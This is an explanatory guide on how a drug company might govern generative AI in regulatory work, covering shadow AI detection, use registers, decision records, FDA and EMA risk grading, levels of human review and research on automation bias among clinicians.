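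A survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG suggests that outright bans may be ineffective. Among employees who use AI, 67% of those whose organisation had banned generative AI had uploaded company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. This does not show that bans make matters worse, because the figures largely leave out employees who obeyed a ban by giving up AI. Some organisations may also have introduced a ban because staff were already uploading such material, as Samsung did in 2023 after finding that staff had put sensitive source code into a public chatbot. The figures do show that a company cannot assume a ban has stopped its staff from using AI. A narrow ban on putting patient data into public chatbots is still sensible, provided staff have somewhere else to do the work.

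Technical logs offer a way to check for AI use without relying on people to disclose it, but they have gaps, which *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes. Network logs show an encrypted connection but not which program opened it, and they miss laptops outside the company network and models that run on the laptop itself. Software inventories list installed products, so they can miss a homemade script, which has no installer. Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers that combines connections to known AI services with settings files, installed software and traces of past activity. They tried it on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out.

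The detector found every agent in most of its five runs. It raised no false alarms on identical programs that connected to a non-AI service, whereas two simpler behaviour-based rules flagged all of them. In about one scan in three, it detected an agent that ran only intermittently. Eight hourly scans would catch such an agent 96% of the time if the scans were independent. But the detector could easily miss a writer who runs a script once for two minutes. Even a perfect detector would show only that a tool ran, not whether its output ended up in a narrative.

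Usually only the person who did the work can supply that, which is the argument for letting people disclose AI use without penalty. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (The Conversation, 2025), by the researchers behind the thirteen trust experiments, suggests that mandatory disclosure can also work if the employer enforces it strictly, for instance with AI detectors. Detectors would help little with the narratives, because they would flag every draft from the approved tool. An amnesty also needs limits. A company can promise not to punish a writer for admitting that she used a chatbot, but if she uploaded identifiable patient data, the company may still have to report a privacy breach.

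*Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, asked people how they interpreted a client's AI policy and, separately, how they would use AI "in reality". A company can ask its own staff the same two questions about its policy. The answers would help it distinguish staff who misread the policy and need a clearer one from staff who understood it but broke it anyway, who probably need a better tool.

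Contractors have a commercial reason not to disclose their use of AI. *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting* points out that disclosure may lead clients to question a consultant's expertise or originality, and a CRO that bills by the hour may also expect questions about its price. The sponsor should ask about the specific work it is buying, because a CRO can answer yes to "Do you use AI?" when only its marketing department does. For a set of narratives, for example, the sponsor should ask which systems and versions wrote, sorted, coded, translated or summarised any part of them, and who checked the results against which source.

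Most companies should start with a good approved tool and a safe way for staff to disclose AI use, then use logs as a cross-check. If 30 people appear in the logs as connecting to chatbots but only five have declared a use, staff are probably using chatbots without declaring it, and the disclosure policy may not be working.

### The register

The company records what it finds in a register that lists uses rather than products. Staff may use one chatbot to write both headings for a training manual and accounts of patients' deaths, and these uses need separate entries. The invented company's entry for its narratives might read as follows.

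| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Drafting 2,000 patient safety narratives for the clinical study report |
| Owner | Head of medical writing, by name |
| Context of use | Turns structured trial data into a chronological account of one participant's serious adverse event. Gives no opinion on whether the drug caused it. |
| Model version | Narrative tool 3.2. The supplier must give 30 days' notice of any change to the tool or the model beneath it. |
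| Data | Trial database export of 14 October 2026: adverse events, doses, laboratory results, other medicines. No patient names. |
| Level of reliance | Writers may accept dates and doses after a light check. They may not treat a draft as complete. Physicians judge causation from the records. |
| Evidence for that level | 300 drafts compared with patients' records. Dates and doses correct in nearly all; omissions not tested. |
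| Next review | At any version change, and by 1 March 2027 at the latest |

The owner must be a person who can stop the use, because a committee is hard to reach quickly when a draft goes wrong. The use's risk grade determines the level of reliance, and the evidence entry lets a reader check whether that level is justified. Here, the entry shows that nobody has tested for omissions.

The version matters because a supplier can change a model without changing the product's name, and the 300 comparisons may then describe a model that no longer exists. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* argues that hospitals should prohibit silent version changes and require repeat testing and a traceable approval for each change. A drug company can apply the same rule to ordinary software by having whoever installs an update check whether it adds an AI feature and, if so, either switch the feature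 off or register its use.

### What the traceability rules already cover

Drug research has long had rules on traceable records. Under ICH E6(R3), the current international standard for running clinical trials, an investigator's source records (the original records of what happened to each participant) should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original, accurate and complete. Anyone who changes a record must leave the original entry readable. Computer systems keep an audit trail, which logs who entered or changed what, when and, where applicable, why.

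In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 sets similar requirements for electronic records. A signed record must also show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

A narrative is not a source record, because the writer derives it from the trial database, so not all of these duties apply directly to its drafts. Where they do apply, they are better for tracing changes than reliance. If a writer pastes in a paragraph from a public chatbot, the audit trail attributes it to the writer. If she compares a draft with the dosing record and finds nothing wrong, the document's audit trail doesn't show the comparison.

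The sixth principle from EMA and the FDA extends traceability to analytical decisions. Choosing which of a patient's forty laboratory results to report is arguably such a decision. But the principle doesn't specify what a person should record when they accept a draft.

### The decision record

A decision record fills that gap for one decision. For the participant with liver injury, it might look like this.

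| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Final wording of the narrative for participant 0417, admitted with liver injury on 12 March 2026 | System |
| AI output | Draft from tool version 3.2, 20 October 2026, 09:14, stored unedited | System |
| Checked against | Dosing record, adverse event form, liver test results | Writer |
| Not checked | Other medicines the participant was taking | Writer |
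| Changed or rejected, and why | Writer added the dose increase of 3 March, nine days before admission. The draft omitted it, and it bears on whether the drug caused the injury. | Writer |
| Approved | Safety physician, by name, 22 October 2026, 15:40. Compared other medicines with the medication record before signing; no change. | Physician and system |

With only the physician's signature, an inspector could tell that she approved the narrative at 15:40 on 22 October. The inspector could not tell that a model had drafted it, that the draft lacked the dose increase, or whether anybody had opened the dosing record. With the decision record, the inspector can compare the stored draft with the final text and repeat each check. The record's "not checked" entry had also shown the physician where to look.

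Detailed records are especially useful when something goes wrong. Suppose the supplier reports in December that version 3.2 leaves out some dose changes. The company's records show that this version drafted 1,200 of the 2,000 narratives, and that writers checked 1,050 of those against the dosing record. The company should check the other 150 at once and recheck a sample of the 1,050, since writers may have missed something. If it had kept only signatures, it would have to start with all 2,000.

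### Keeping the record from becoming a formality

Staff with 2,000 forms to complete may well fill them all in the same way. If they copy the same three sources from one record to the next, the records are no better evidence than the signature was. Long forms make this worse. At two minutes each, the writers' entries would take about 67 hours for the whole project. A ten-minute form would take 333 hours, and staff would probably give each box less thought.

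A field is worth including in the record if a different answer would lead someone to act differently. The model version is worth recording because it can be used to identify the drafts affected by a fault. Listing the sources that were and weren't checked lets the next reader see what remains to be done. Recording changes and the reasons for them shows where the model fails, and later lets the company calculate how often people override it. The system can record the draft, model version, names and times automatically, so the writer only has to enter which sources were and weren't checked, what was changed, and why.

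Decision records can omit other common fields. Nobody acts on a box that reads "I have critically reviewed this output", because everyone ticks it. Writers' ratings of their own reliance are a poor guide to their behaviour. The reason for using AI needs to be recorded only once, in the register. Low-risk uses, such as the training manual headings, need a line in the register but no decision records.

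The company also has to test whether the entries are true. Each month someone could take 50 of one writer's entries that say she checked the dosing record, and look in the database's access log to see whether she opened it. If she opened it for only 12 of them, the manager should first find out whether she had time to do more. If the company punishes writers who honestly enter "not checked", they will stop entering it, and narratives will still go unchecked.

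## Deciding how much to rely on an AI output

The invented company has to decide how much reliance on the narrative drafts to allow and record that level in its register. FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, gives the most detailed official method for setting that level. It applies when a company uses AI to produce information that supports a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Such decisions include FDA's rulings and the steps companies take to comply with its rules, such as releasing a batch.

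The FDA guidance still appears to be a draft as of December 2026. The US health department's database listed it as a draft in July, and no final version seems to have come out since. That same month, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. Companies can use the method now, but the FDA may still change it.

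### The seven steps

In condensed form, the FDA's steps are these:

1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

"Credible" here means that the company has provided evidence to justify trust in a model's performance in one context of use. The company works out how much evidence it needs in steps 1 to 3, then gathers and evaluates it in the remaining steps. For a low-risk model, the FDA may ask for very little information about the design, data and training. For a high-risk model, it may ask for full details of all three and more, and it expects stricter acceptance criteria.

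**The question of interest** is the specific question, decision or concern that the model addresses. It should be about the patient or the product rather than whether the model is accurate, because an accurate answer to the wrong question can still hurt someone.

**The context of use** is the model's role and scope in answering that question. The company describes what the model will do, how people will use its output, and whether they will also use other evidence, such as laboratory tests or clinical data.

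**Model risk** combines two ratings, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the AI's evidence contributes relative to the other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is how severe and how likely the harm would be if the answer were wrong. The company rates them separately and doesn't consider the model when rating the consequence, so using a better model doesn't change that rating.

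The FDA combines the two ratings using a grid rather than a formula, with risk rising from low to high as either rating rises. The resulting risk applies to a particular use of the software, not to the software itself. The FDA leaves the ratings to the judgement of subject experts. It adapted the idea from an engineering standard for computer simulations of medical devices.

### Drug A and Drug B

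The FDA works through two hypothetical examples but stops after assessing model risk in each, because the right tests depend on the details of each programme.

Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, although the data showed that some were at low risk. The sponsor now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from their initial characteristics and laboratory values, and send low-risk participants home after the dose. The question of interest is which participants can safely skip the hospital stay. The model's prediction alone will decide this, so model influence is high. A participant wrongly predicted to be low-risk could have the reaction far from treatment, so the consequence is also high. Because both are high, the model risk is high.

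Drug B is an injectable drug that comes in multidose vials. The manufacturer wants an AI system to examine images of every vial and detect wrong fill volumes. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, for instance if a nurse cannot draw out the amount on the label, so the consequence is high. The manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample of vials before releasing each batch, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low. It rates the model risk as medium.

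Now suppose the manufacturer drops the sampling to save time. The camera, the software, its error rate and the harm from a badly filled vial all stay the same. But the model is now the only evidence on fill volume, so its influence rises from low to high and the model risk from medium to high. The FDA does not work through this case, but the higher risk rating follows from the definitions. The manufacturer would then have to test the model to the standard for a high-risk use, which could easily cost more than the sampling did.

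The Drug A sponsor could instead rely less on the model by adding a blood test, four hours after dosing, that detects early signs of the reaction. It would send home only participants whom both the model and the test had cleared. The reaction would be just as dangerous, but the decision would no longer depend on the model alone.

The low rating for Drug B is slightly too lenient. If the filling machine underfills vials all day, a sample of 50 from a batch of 20,000 will show it. If only 20 scattered vials are underfilled, the sample will probably contain none of them, and only the model can catch them before they reach patients. The other evidence therefore lowers the model's influence on judgments about the whole batch, but hardly changes its influence on judgments about a particular vial. A company that claims a low rating should be able to name the errors its other evidence would reveal.

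### Whether a signature lowers the rating

Having a person sign off an AI output, as many companies would in response to a high rating, does not by itself lower the model's influence under the FDA's definition. Model influence compares the AI's evidence with other evidence, and a signature adds no evidence about a patient or a vial. If a physician countersigns each of the Drug A model's predictions after seeing only that prediction, the model is still the sole source of information about risk. But if she also reads the participant's history, finds a heart condition that the model had no data on, and keeps the participant in hospital, she has used other evidence and the model's influence is lower.

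This is an inference, since the FDA does not discuss signatures in the passages on model risk, but it fits the agency's treatment of oversight. The FDA says a company should adjust the level of oversight, the strictness of testing and the amount of documentation to the model risk. A company would be reasoning in a circle if it rated a use as low-risk because a person will oversee it, then reduced the oversight because the use is low-risk.

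*Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacovigilance*, published in December 2025 by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), gives human involvement more credit. Regulators, companies and academics worked together on the report. They count the extent of human involvement as part of the context that determines risk, and consider a model riskier if it works unchecked than if it works with a person. They also concede that human review does not by itself guarantee accurate output.

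A company can respect both positions by crediting a reviewer only with what she adds. For a medical writer, that means reading the patient's records herself rather than relying on the draft's account of them. They can be the same records the model used.

### Grading the narratives

For the 2,000 narratives, the question of interest is what happened to each participant before, during and after the serious adverse event. The register already gives the context of use. The model makes several decisions in each draft, and the writer has different evidence for judging each one, so a single grade for the whole narrative would hide important differences.

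| What the model settles | Other evidence | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and doses | Light check against the trial database | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Which facts to include, if the writer only reads the draft | None | High | High | High |
| Which facts to include, if the writer goes through the records | Dosing record, laboratory results, other medicines | Low | High | Medium |
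| Wording and order of sentences | Writer's own editing | Low | Low | Low |

The consequence is high in most rows because a wrong date or a missing dose increase can hide the drug's part in an injury, and a handful of liver injuries can change a regulator's view of a drug. A case such as a participant who broke a wrist in a car crash may deserve a lower rating. The regulator also receives the data tables, so a single faulty narrative is not the only evidence, but narratives exist to spare reviewers from piecing each case together from those tables. A model that tends to leave out dose changes will also do so in many narratives at once.

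The table leaves out the company's earlier comparison of 300 drafts with patients' records because good test results do not lower model risk. Such results count in the later steps, as evidence that the model is good enough for a use with that level of risk. The comparison did not cover omissions, so writers need to go through the records until the company has tested for them.

The FDA's draft may or may not cover this use. The agency excludes AI used for "operational efficiencies", such as drafting a regulatory submission, but only if the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. The company could argue that its model changes nothing in the trial database or the statistical analysis, so the results are as reliable as before. But the regulator learns about individual injuries partly from the narratives. The FDA's examples of AI that supports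 regulatory decisions also include similar work, the processing of side-effect reports after a drug is approved.

The exclusion is also hard to rely on in practice, because the company cannot know that its drafts do not affect the reliability of the results until someone has checked what they omit. That check is much of the work the company hoped to avoid by using the exclusion. The FDA encourages sponsors who are unsure to ask early. Going through the first three steps for the narratives might take an afternoon, so the company should do it in any case and keep the result on file.

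### A ladder of reliance

After grading how much is at stake, the company still has to decide what its people will do. CIOMS describes a continuum, from AI that only prepares material for a person to assess to a nearly automatic system with human quality checks. Four levels are enough for most purposes.

| Rung | What it would mean for the narratives | What people contribute | What the company should know first |
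|---|---|---|---|
| AI suggests | A writer prepares the narrative from the records, then looks at what the model would have included | The whole account | Whether the suggestions are worth the time |
| AI drafts and a person checks all | The model drafts 2,000 narratives and writers compare each with the records | A check of every draft | How many of the errors the writers find |
| AI acts and a person samples | The drafts go into the report and writers check 200 of them | A check of one draft in ten | How often the model errs, including by omission |
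| AI decides alone | The drafts go to the regulator unread | The decision to use the model, and to stop | Whether its errors are rare or harmless enough for nobody to look |

When a company relies more on a model by reducing human checks, it also raises model influence, because people supply less of the evidence. If writers check only 200 of 2,000 narratives, the model alone determines what the other 1,800 contain. Checking the sample may give a good estimate of the error rate in those 1,800, but it doesn't correct their errors. The company should therefore grade the use as if it were new before reducing the checks.

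The consequences of an error limit how much it is reasonable to rely on an AI output. CIOMS gives the example of software that looks for duplicate side-effect reports in a very large database. The duplicates it misses have little or no effect on patients' safety, so a company can rely heavily on such a tool even if its record is mediocre. Late detection of a serious new side effect in a widely used drug is very rare, but it could harm a great many people, so a company should hesitate to let a model decide alone which reports deserve attention.

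The level of reliance can vary between cases within a single use. CIOMS suggests that a system could pass difficult cases to a specialist and handle the rest. This saves a lot of work if the system can identify the difficult cases. It may not help much with omissions, because if the system misses a dose increase, nothing obvious would prompt it to flag the draft.

CIOMS also accepts that a company can come to rely more on a model over time. At first, a person reviews a large share of the output. The company then gradually reduces the number, frequency or depth of the checks as the model performs well on measures the company chose in advance. If performance slips, the company increases the checks again. For example, if a model that sorts side-effect reports starts to miss serious ones, CIOMS would have people review every report the model has labelled "not serious" until someone understands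 the problem. This takes less work than reviewing every report, and it still covers the serious ones the model mislabelled.

### In the loop and on the loop

Regulators often describe these arrangements by where the human stands in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data and produces a result. CIOMS takes its main definitions from the European Commission's ethics guidelines. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle. A human on the loop can intervene while the system is being designed and monitors it in operation. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides whether and when to use it.

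Under these definitions, a writer who checks every draft is in the loop, and one who checks a sample is on the loop. But CIOMS acknowledges that usage varies, and its own summary defines the terms differently. In the summary, a human is in the loop when the decision results from an interaction between person and machine, and on the loop when a person checks a result the machine has produced. A writer who checks every finished draft could therefore count as on the loop.

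The Commission's definition also requires only that a person be able to intervene, so a physician who could open every patient's record but never does still counts as in the loop. A company that promises only a "human in the loop" therefore commits to little, and would do better to write down which outputs the person sees, whether she sees them before they take effect, which sources she compares them with, and whether she can overrule them.

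### How European regulators set the level

EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) covers the whole life of a medicine, from discovery to monitoring after approval. Like the FDA, EMA relates risk to the context of use and to how much influence the AI has, but it separates "high patient risk", where a use affects patients' safety, from "high regulatory impact", where a use substantially affects a regulator's decision. According to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, EMA had earlier written "high risk" but changed the wording after the EU's AI Act gave that phrase a specific legal meaning.

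The separation is useful for the running example. The Drug A model has high patient risk because its mistakes reach participants the same day. A faulty narrative harms nobody in the trial, which is already over, but it may mislead the regulator about a drug that many people will later take. A company that considered only the safety of trial participants would miss that risk.

EMA's expectations also change with the stage of development. For a late-stage trial on which approval depends, it wants the sponsor to freeze the model before anyone sees the unblinded data, and it does not accept models that keep learning during the trial. It is more flexible about side-effect reports after approval, and allows models to keep learning as they classify reports if the company validates and monitors them. EMA also does not rule out AI that operates with no human in the loop, but it expects a plan that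 covers how the model could fail, what the consequences would be, and how the company would suspend it.

EMA is stricter about drafting. It says companies that use AI to write, edit or translate product information, such as the official summary for prescribers, should supervise it closely, because language models tend to produce plausible text that is wrong or incomplete. Before submission, the company must make sure that all generated text is factually and syntactically correct. Taken literally, this rule would still allow the liver injury draft that left out the dose increase, even though EMA names incompleteness as a danger. A company that applies the rule to its narratives should also check that they are complete.

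The EU's draft rules for manufacturing would go further and exclude some kinds of AI from critical uses, however closely people supervise them. *Annex 22*, published for consultation in July 2025, is a proposed addition to the EU guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). EMA's inspectors wrote it with PIC/S, an international association of inspectorates. For critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft would allow only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". A company could use them in other manufacturing work, with qualified staff responsible for making sure that each output is suitable.

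The Drug B camera system could probably meet these conditions if the manufacturer froze it and tested it properly. A language model that writes master production records, as the AI agents did at Purolea, probably could not, because mistakes in those records affect the product directly. The FDA would accept the same use if the quality unit reviewed the records. A manufacturer that sells in both markets would therefore get different answers from the two regulators about the same document. The narratives are outside the annex because they are not part of manufacturing.

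The exclusion may not remain in the final version. ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, asked the drafters to allow generative and continuously learning models in critical uses if companies evaluate them rigorously and justify their use based on risk. Many other respondents also opposed a categorical ban, according to GMP Publishing. EMA sought expert views on possible safeguards for such models at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, according to its *Good manufacturing practice* page. It asked how much human oversight a company would still need with these safeguards, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for such models under any combination of safeguards and oversight.

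Drapeau (2026) reported in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the annex was not final as of 11 August 2026, and that EMA's inspectors planned to give the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of the year. No final annex appears to be in force as of early December, so manufacturers still have only the 2025 wording to plan with.

Drapeau explains why language models fit the draft badly. A company cannot show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. A model's account of its own reasoning is just more output, and the probability it assigns to its words does not measure whether they are true. The supplier may also change the model without the company noticing. These objections apply equally to the narrative tool, and the first is a good reason to test that tool on recent trial data that the supplier cannot have had.

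Under the draft annex, when a person makes the decision and the company has tested the model less thoroughly, the company may also need a person to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is. It should monitor that person's training and performance, as it would for any other manual work. Drapeau concludes that the less assurance a company has about the model, the more it needs about the person. He thinks a company should qualify a reviewer for one use of one version of one system, and reassess her when the use, version or system changes.

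Another clause would require a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau points out that most organisations have never measured the error rate of their human process, and the invented company probably hasn't either. To say whether the model is worse, the company would first need to know how often its writers omitted dose changes when they wrote narratives by hand.

### Whether review may shrink as reliability grows

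This sliding scale is in dispute in the United States. In May 2026 Michael Davis, the acting head of the FDA's drug centre, said AI can be a legitimate aid in manufacturing compliance, but that an expert from the firm's quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendation from an AI agent" before anyone acts on it. He said the FDA would treat substituting AI for expert judgement as a violation of manufacturing rules. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green quote the statement in National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) and ask how much review it requires.

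The lawyers would welcome a standard that let a company review less as it proved its tool more reliable. They argue that this would encourage innovation, because companies adopt these tools to save effort. Without a clear standard, they say, quality staff have a strong incentive to keep reviewing everything, since they may be held responsible for a violation if they review too little. They suggest that the FDA could assess tools itself, perhaps through a voluntary programme, so that manufacturers would not each have to prove the same tool reliable.

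Davis's case for full review is strong when the output is a procedure or a specification. A plant has a limited number of these documents, and a mistake in one can affect every batch made under it, so reviewing them fully is little work compared with the harm it might prevent. The law already requires the quality unit to approve them, whether a person or an AI wrote the draft. A record of good drafts is weak evidence about the next one if it concerns a different product. A rule that let firms review less once they were satisfied with their tools would also be easy to abuse, because the firms with the least expertise would be the worst judges of when to be satisfied.

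Davis's wording works badly for repetitive, narrow tasks. If the Drug B system counts as an AI agent, each of its 20,000 verdicts on a batch is an output, and an expert who had to approve every one might as well inspect the vials directly. The FDA's own draft guidance rates that system as medium risk and describes measuring only a sample. Perhaps Davis meant only agents that write documents or recommend actions, in which case the FDA could clarify this.

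The lawyers do not define the hardest term, "validated reliability." It might mean a supplier's test on its own documents, or it might mean a rate of errors and omissions measured for this version of the tool, in this plant, on this kind of document. Only the measured rate would justify less review. Even then, reducing the review raises the model's influence, so the company needs stronger evidence after the reduction than before. Proven reliability can justify a step up in reliance, but a company that treats each good result as a reason to cut review again will eventually have a high-risk use supported only by evidence sufficient for a medium-risk one.

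Both sides also have to address how thorough the review should be. An expert who followed Davis's rule by reading every procedure in full, but without consulting the regulations, would probably have missed Purolea's lack of process validation. An expert who checked only half the documents against the regulations would have had a better chance of finding it.

It is most sensible to base the level of reliance on the kind of output. An expert should review every document that governs later work, such as a procedure or specification, however good the tool has become. For large numbers of similar outputs with a right answer, such as fill volumes, the quality unit could approve a tested method once and then supervise the results. That approval would include the sampling and the error rate at which production stops.

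The narratives fall between these, and Davis's statement does not apply to them because they are not manufacturing records. Their dates and doses have right answers, so the company could reasonably check only a sample of those if a larger comparison confirms the result from the first 300 drafts. Writers should keep searching every patient's records for missing facts, at least until the company has measured how often the model leaves something out and how often the writers notice. The company should return both tasks to full checking when it adopts a new version of the tool.

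## How well people catch AI errors

Having writers and physicians check every narrative helps only if they notice its errors. In experiments, professionals often accept faulty AI output, including some errors they would have avoided working alone. Researchers mostly attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to miss what it leaves out.

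### Automation bias and deliberate deference

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. A physician would make this error if she signed a draft narrative that dated a liver injury before the patient's first dose while the correct dates were open on her screen. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt them to. The physician would make this error if the draft left out a dose increase and she never thought to look at the dosing record.

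*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained both complacency and bias as problems of how people allocate their attention, so neither error requires laziness. People are especially likely to skip checking for themselves when they have a lot to think about, like a physician with 2,000 narratives to sign.

People can also miss errors in advice from other people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. The company therefore shouldn't assume that its physicians were good at finding mistakes in narratives when colleagues wrote them.

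A reviewer can also sign off on an AI error through deliberate deference, which means she doubts the output but accepts it because she would have to justify disagreeing. Suppose a safety physician suspects that a draft has left out a relevant medicine. She can accept the draft just by signing it, but to change it she has to write an explanation, delay the submission and perhaps defend herself to her manager. Unlike a physician with automation bias, she won't be surprised if the error comes to light later.

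Training physicians to be more attentive does not reduce deliberate deference, because a physician who deliberately defers to an AI has already noticed the problem. Experiments also measure deliberate deference poorly, because a participant who overrules an AI on a simulated case has no manager to answer to. This deference could make workplace results worse than the laboratory results below.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

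The best-known earlier experiment is from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

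Those differences probably overstate the harm from bad advice. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not measure how well the radiologists performed without AI. An inexperienced radiologist who scores 79.7% with correct suggestions might score much lower alone, so part of the drop may come from losing useful help.

Physicians also follow faulty advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment.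 If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. This trial also had no group working without AI, so it shows how much worse physicians did with faulty recommendations than with unaltered ones, but not whether they would have done better alone.

In the experiment closest to checking narratives, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained significant errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft unedited, and 90% said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance (Medical Economics, *Pros and cons of AI patient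 portal messages*).

One of the four drafts, like the liver injury narrative, left out the crucial fact. A child had the signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, but the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses. Five of the 20 physicians caught the problem. The experiment didn't compare these drafts with drafts by a colleague, so some of the misses may reflect how people read any draft that looks competent.

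A pilot study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 measured omission errors, in which people miss a problem that the AI also missed. Ten readers of screening mammograms interpreted 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking cameras showed that the readers also looked at these images slightly less when using the AI.

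The same readers did better with the AI on 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, correctly dismissing 39% of them compared with 21% without it. Perhaps they became less willing to call anyone back in the second round, which would reduce both false alarms and detected cancers. But the result also fits a simpler explanation, that readers can examine and reject a false mark but have nothing to examine when the AI fails to mark a cancer.

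It is less clear whether people find omissions harder to catch than other errors in text. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from conversations, says omissions may be particularly difficult because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted objective errors. Even if people catch both equally often, omissions may do more damage because they are more common. In three audits cited in the same paper, omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in AI-drafted clinical notes.

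### Whether people and AI do better together

An AI that sometimes misleads people can still improve their work overall. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was fairly small, about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23).

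The average concealed differences between tasks. Combining people with AI lowered performance on decisions and raised it on creating content, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025). Teams also tended to outperform both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. The narratives involve both kinds of task, because drafting one is creating content and choosing whether to accept it is a decision. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall effect.

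Trials of physicians using language models have mostly found the same shortfall since then. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials with better results for the physicians. In the 2025 trial, GPT-4 raised their scores on patient care but made them slower. In the 2026 trial, AI improved their diagnoses whether they consulted it first or second. Neither trial showed physicians with AI clearly outperforming the AI alone.

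It remains unclear when people and AI do better together than either does alone, according to *AutoAnalysis* (2026). The paper describes a meta-analysis of this question that automatically finds and adds new experiments.

### What has been tried to help

One remedy is to have people judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred noticeably more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first. But people who judge first can still abandon a correct answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but in the 48 decisions where the physician was initially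 right and the AI was wrong, physicians gave up their correct answer about a third of the time.

Judging first also takes time, and rebuilding every narrative before opening its draft would cancel the company's saving. A physician could instead skim the patient's records and list the facts the narrative should include before reading the draft. At 15 minutes per narrative, that would take 500 hours. Nobody seems to have tested whether this shorter method works.

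The evidence on explanations is the most contradictory. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than a diagnosis. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, were only 2.5 points more accurate than those without AI, a difference that could be chance.

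The lists of alternative diagnoses made wrong answers more persuasive. When the first diagnosis on the list and its justification were both wrong, the radiologists gave that diagnosis 80.0% of the time, compared with 30.6% for a wrong diagnosis presented alone and 30.4% for one presented with step-by-step reasoning. The lists may have been so convincing because they look like the careful thinking that medical schools teach.

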